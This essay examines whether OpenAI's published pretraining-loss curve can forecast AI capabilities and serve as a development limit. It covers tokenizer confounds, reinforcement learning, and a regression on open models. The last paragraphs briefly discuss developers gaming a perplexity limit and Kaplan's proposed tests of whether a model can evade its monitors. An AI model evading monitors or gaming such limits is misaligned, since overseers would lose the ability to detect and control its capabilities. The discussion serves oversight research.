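Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from the company's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitting two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

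These are trends over time, not compute-quality curves. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. Guessing the compute can be misleading. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, an Anthropic co-founder disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, far less than outsiders had assumed. Anyone who fitted a scaling law to the outsiders' estimates would have attributed improvements to compute that actually came from algorithms.

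The bend may also reflect a backlog at OpenAI. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Solving the problem would have let it apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute within a few months. If so, the steep part of the curve is a poor basis for extrapolation, because OpenAI could clear that backlog only once. The explanation relies on public remarks and outside estimates of OpenAI's training runs, but it fits the timing well.

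It is also unclear why the loss broke its trend when capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR researchers' hypothesis of 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model with weaker pretraining could keep up on an index by making better use of long reasoning. Scores on single benchmarks likewise depend on the token budget. METR describes its note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

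### Was the loss measured on the wrong text?

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI had measured its loss on code. Recent models train with more emphasis on programming, so their loss on code could fall much faster than their loss on other text. The objection is reasonable, because changing the validation data reversed comparisons between models in Lourie's study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI describes the held-out dataset as small.

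A change of tokenizer can also distort the curve. Suppose a model predicts a passage of 250 tokens with a loss of 0.90 per token, or 225 in total. If another tokenizer splits the same passage into 300 tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the total is still 225 but the loss per token is 0.75. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look better than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes largely removes the problem.

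OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, GPT-4's loss would look too low next to those of later models, because the newer tokenizer usually splits a text into fewer tokens. That might partly explain why the chart is nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and scores 27 points higher on Epoch's index. But a change made in 2024 can't by itself explain a bend in 2026.

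### The same loss with different scores

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for forecasts based on loss because it happens after pretraining and doesn't affect the base model's loss. In this stage, developers reward a model for good answers and successful actions. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit on AI development.

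Kaplan's main evidence, as Faisal reports it, combines OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the capability index. Epoch's public scores for the same models are similar:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

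The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores span 22 points on Anthropic's index. At 14 points a year, that is about a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly identical losses, and they score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives something like a lower bound on capability, but not an upper bound.

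In the table, loss predicts scores better when the models compared share a training recipe. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 uses long reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. Some of that gap could come from better training after pretraining, since GPT-4.5 was released nine months later. But individual tasks show the same pattern, with a scaling law working within a recipe and failing when something outside the formula changes. Here, the change was reinforcement learning for reasoning.

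Written reasoning has helped far more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 don't imply an equal gain on every task. Using the index to forecast a factual test could overestimate o3's score. For a mathematics test, a forecast based on loss would have predicted no gain.

### How fast do models improve at a fixed perplexity?

Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher who did the work at the research group Aether, estimated how much progress loss leaves out. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The method was a linear regression:

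index score = b₀ + b₁·(base model's log-perplexity) + b₂·(release date)

The coefficient b₂ is the yearly gain in score among models whose base models predict text equally well. It was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the regression explained 90% of the variation in scores. The highest score among open models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast as that, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

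The percentage depends on the rate used for comparison. Ivanov cites an Epoch estimate of 16.6 points a year for the best models of any kind, and 6.9 points a year is only 42% of that. Ivanov also acknowledges that closed models may not improve in the same way.

The rate at fixed perplexity probably isn't constant either. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI gained about 18 points on Epoch's index in 11 months with almost no change in loss, nearly three times Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year. This is probably because all 19 of Ivanov's models were already reasoning models, so the regression doesn't include the large gain from introducing reasoning. A forecaster could use Ivanov's rate for a period of gradual refinement, but it would badly underestimate the gain from another change of that kind.

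Ivanov also tested the objection about code, using new text that none of the models could have seen in training. The main result hardly changed whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or a mixture of other material. This is reassuring about comparisons across open models. It is somewhat less reassuring about OpenAI's chart, which relies only on OpenAI's own code, because each of Ivanov's three measures averaged three datasets and the correlations between individual datasets were not always as strong.

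### Which forecasts can rest on an aggregate?

Aggregate measures cancel noise, but they also help forecasts because a single factor explains a large part of the differences between models on many sets of benchmarks. A model's general strength therefore helps predict its score on a test it hasn't taken, though the errors can still be substantial. If scores on a task vary between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the general factor explains 75% of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 10 points.

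An index of benchmark scores is useful for forecasting the overall pace of progress, comparing developers whose scores are far apart, or estimating a missing score on a benchmark much like those in the index. Loss is useful for checking whether a pretraining run is on course, as long as the tokenizer and validation text stay the same.

Forecasters need a task's own curve to predict when models will pass a particular threshold on it. They also need it for work that developers haven't trained for and for tasks on which current models still score at chance. Du's group warned in 2024 that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a threshold, so they can't be predicted from models with higher loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer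 Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Even the size of the step that range represents is hard to judge, because the floor on the loss is unknown. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.60, but only a fifteenth if it is 0.40. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor as one of four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges, along with comparing developers, connecting loss to tests that people can act on, and accounting for progress outside pretraining.

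Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. Using an aggregate measure as a limit would give developers a reason to influence it, a problem forecasters don't usually face. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch such an obvious trick but might struggle with subtler ones, and they support the limit as part of a broader set of measures.

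A forecaster can also combine the two approaches, as Ruan's group did, by first predicting general measures of ability and then converting them into a score on the specific task. The conversion still has to be estimated from models that have measurable ability on the task and were trained with roughly the same recipe as the next model.

According to Faisal, Kaplan's alternative to a limit on loss also combines general and specific measurements. It would use an index score taken after all training, experiments on whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. The index could rise by the same amount whether or not a model had become better at evading monitors, so only the experiments could detect that change.
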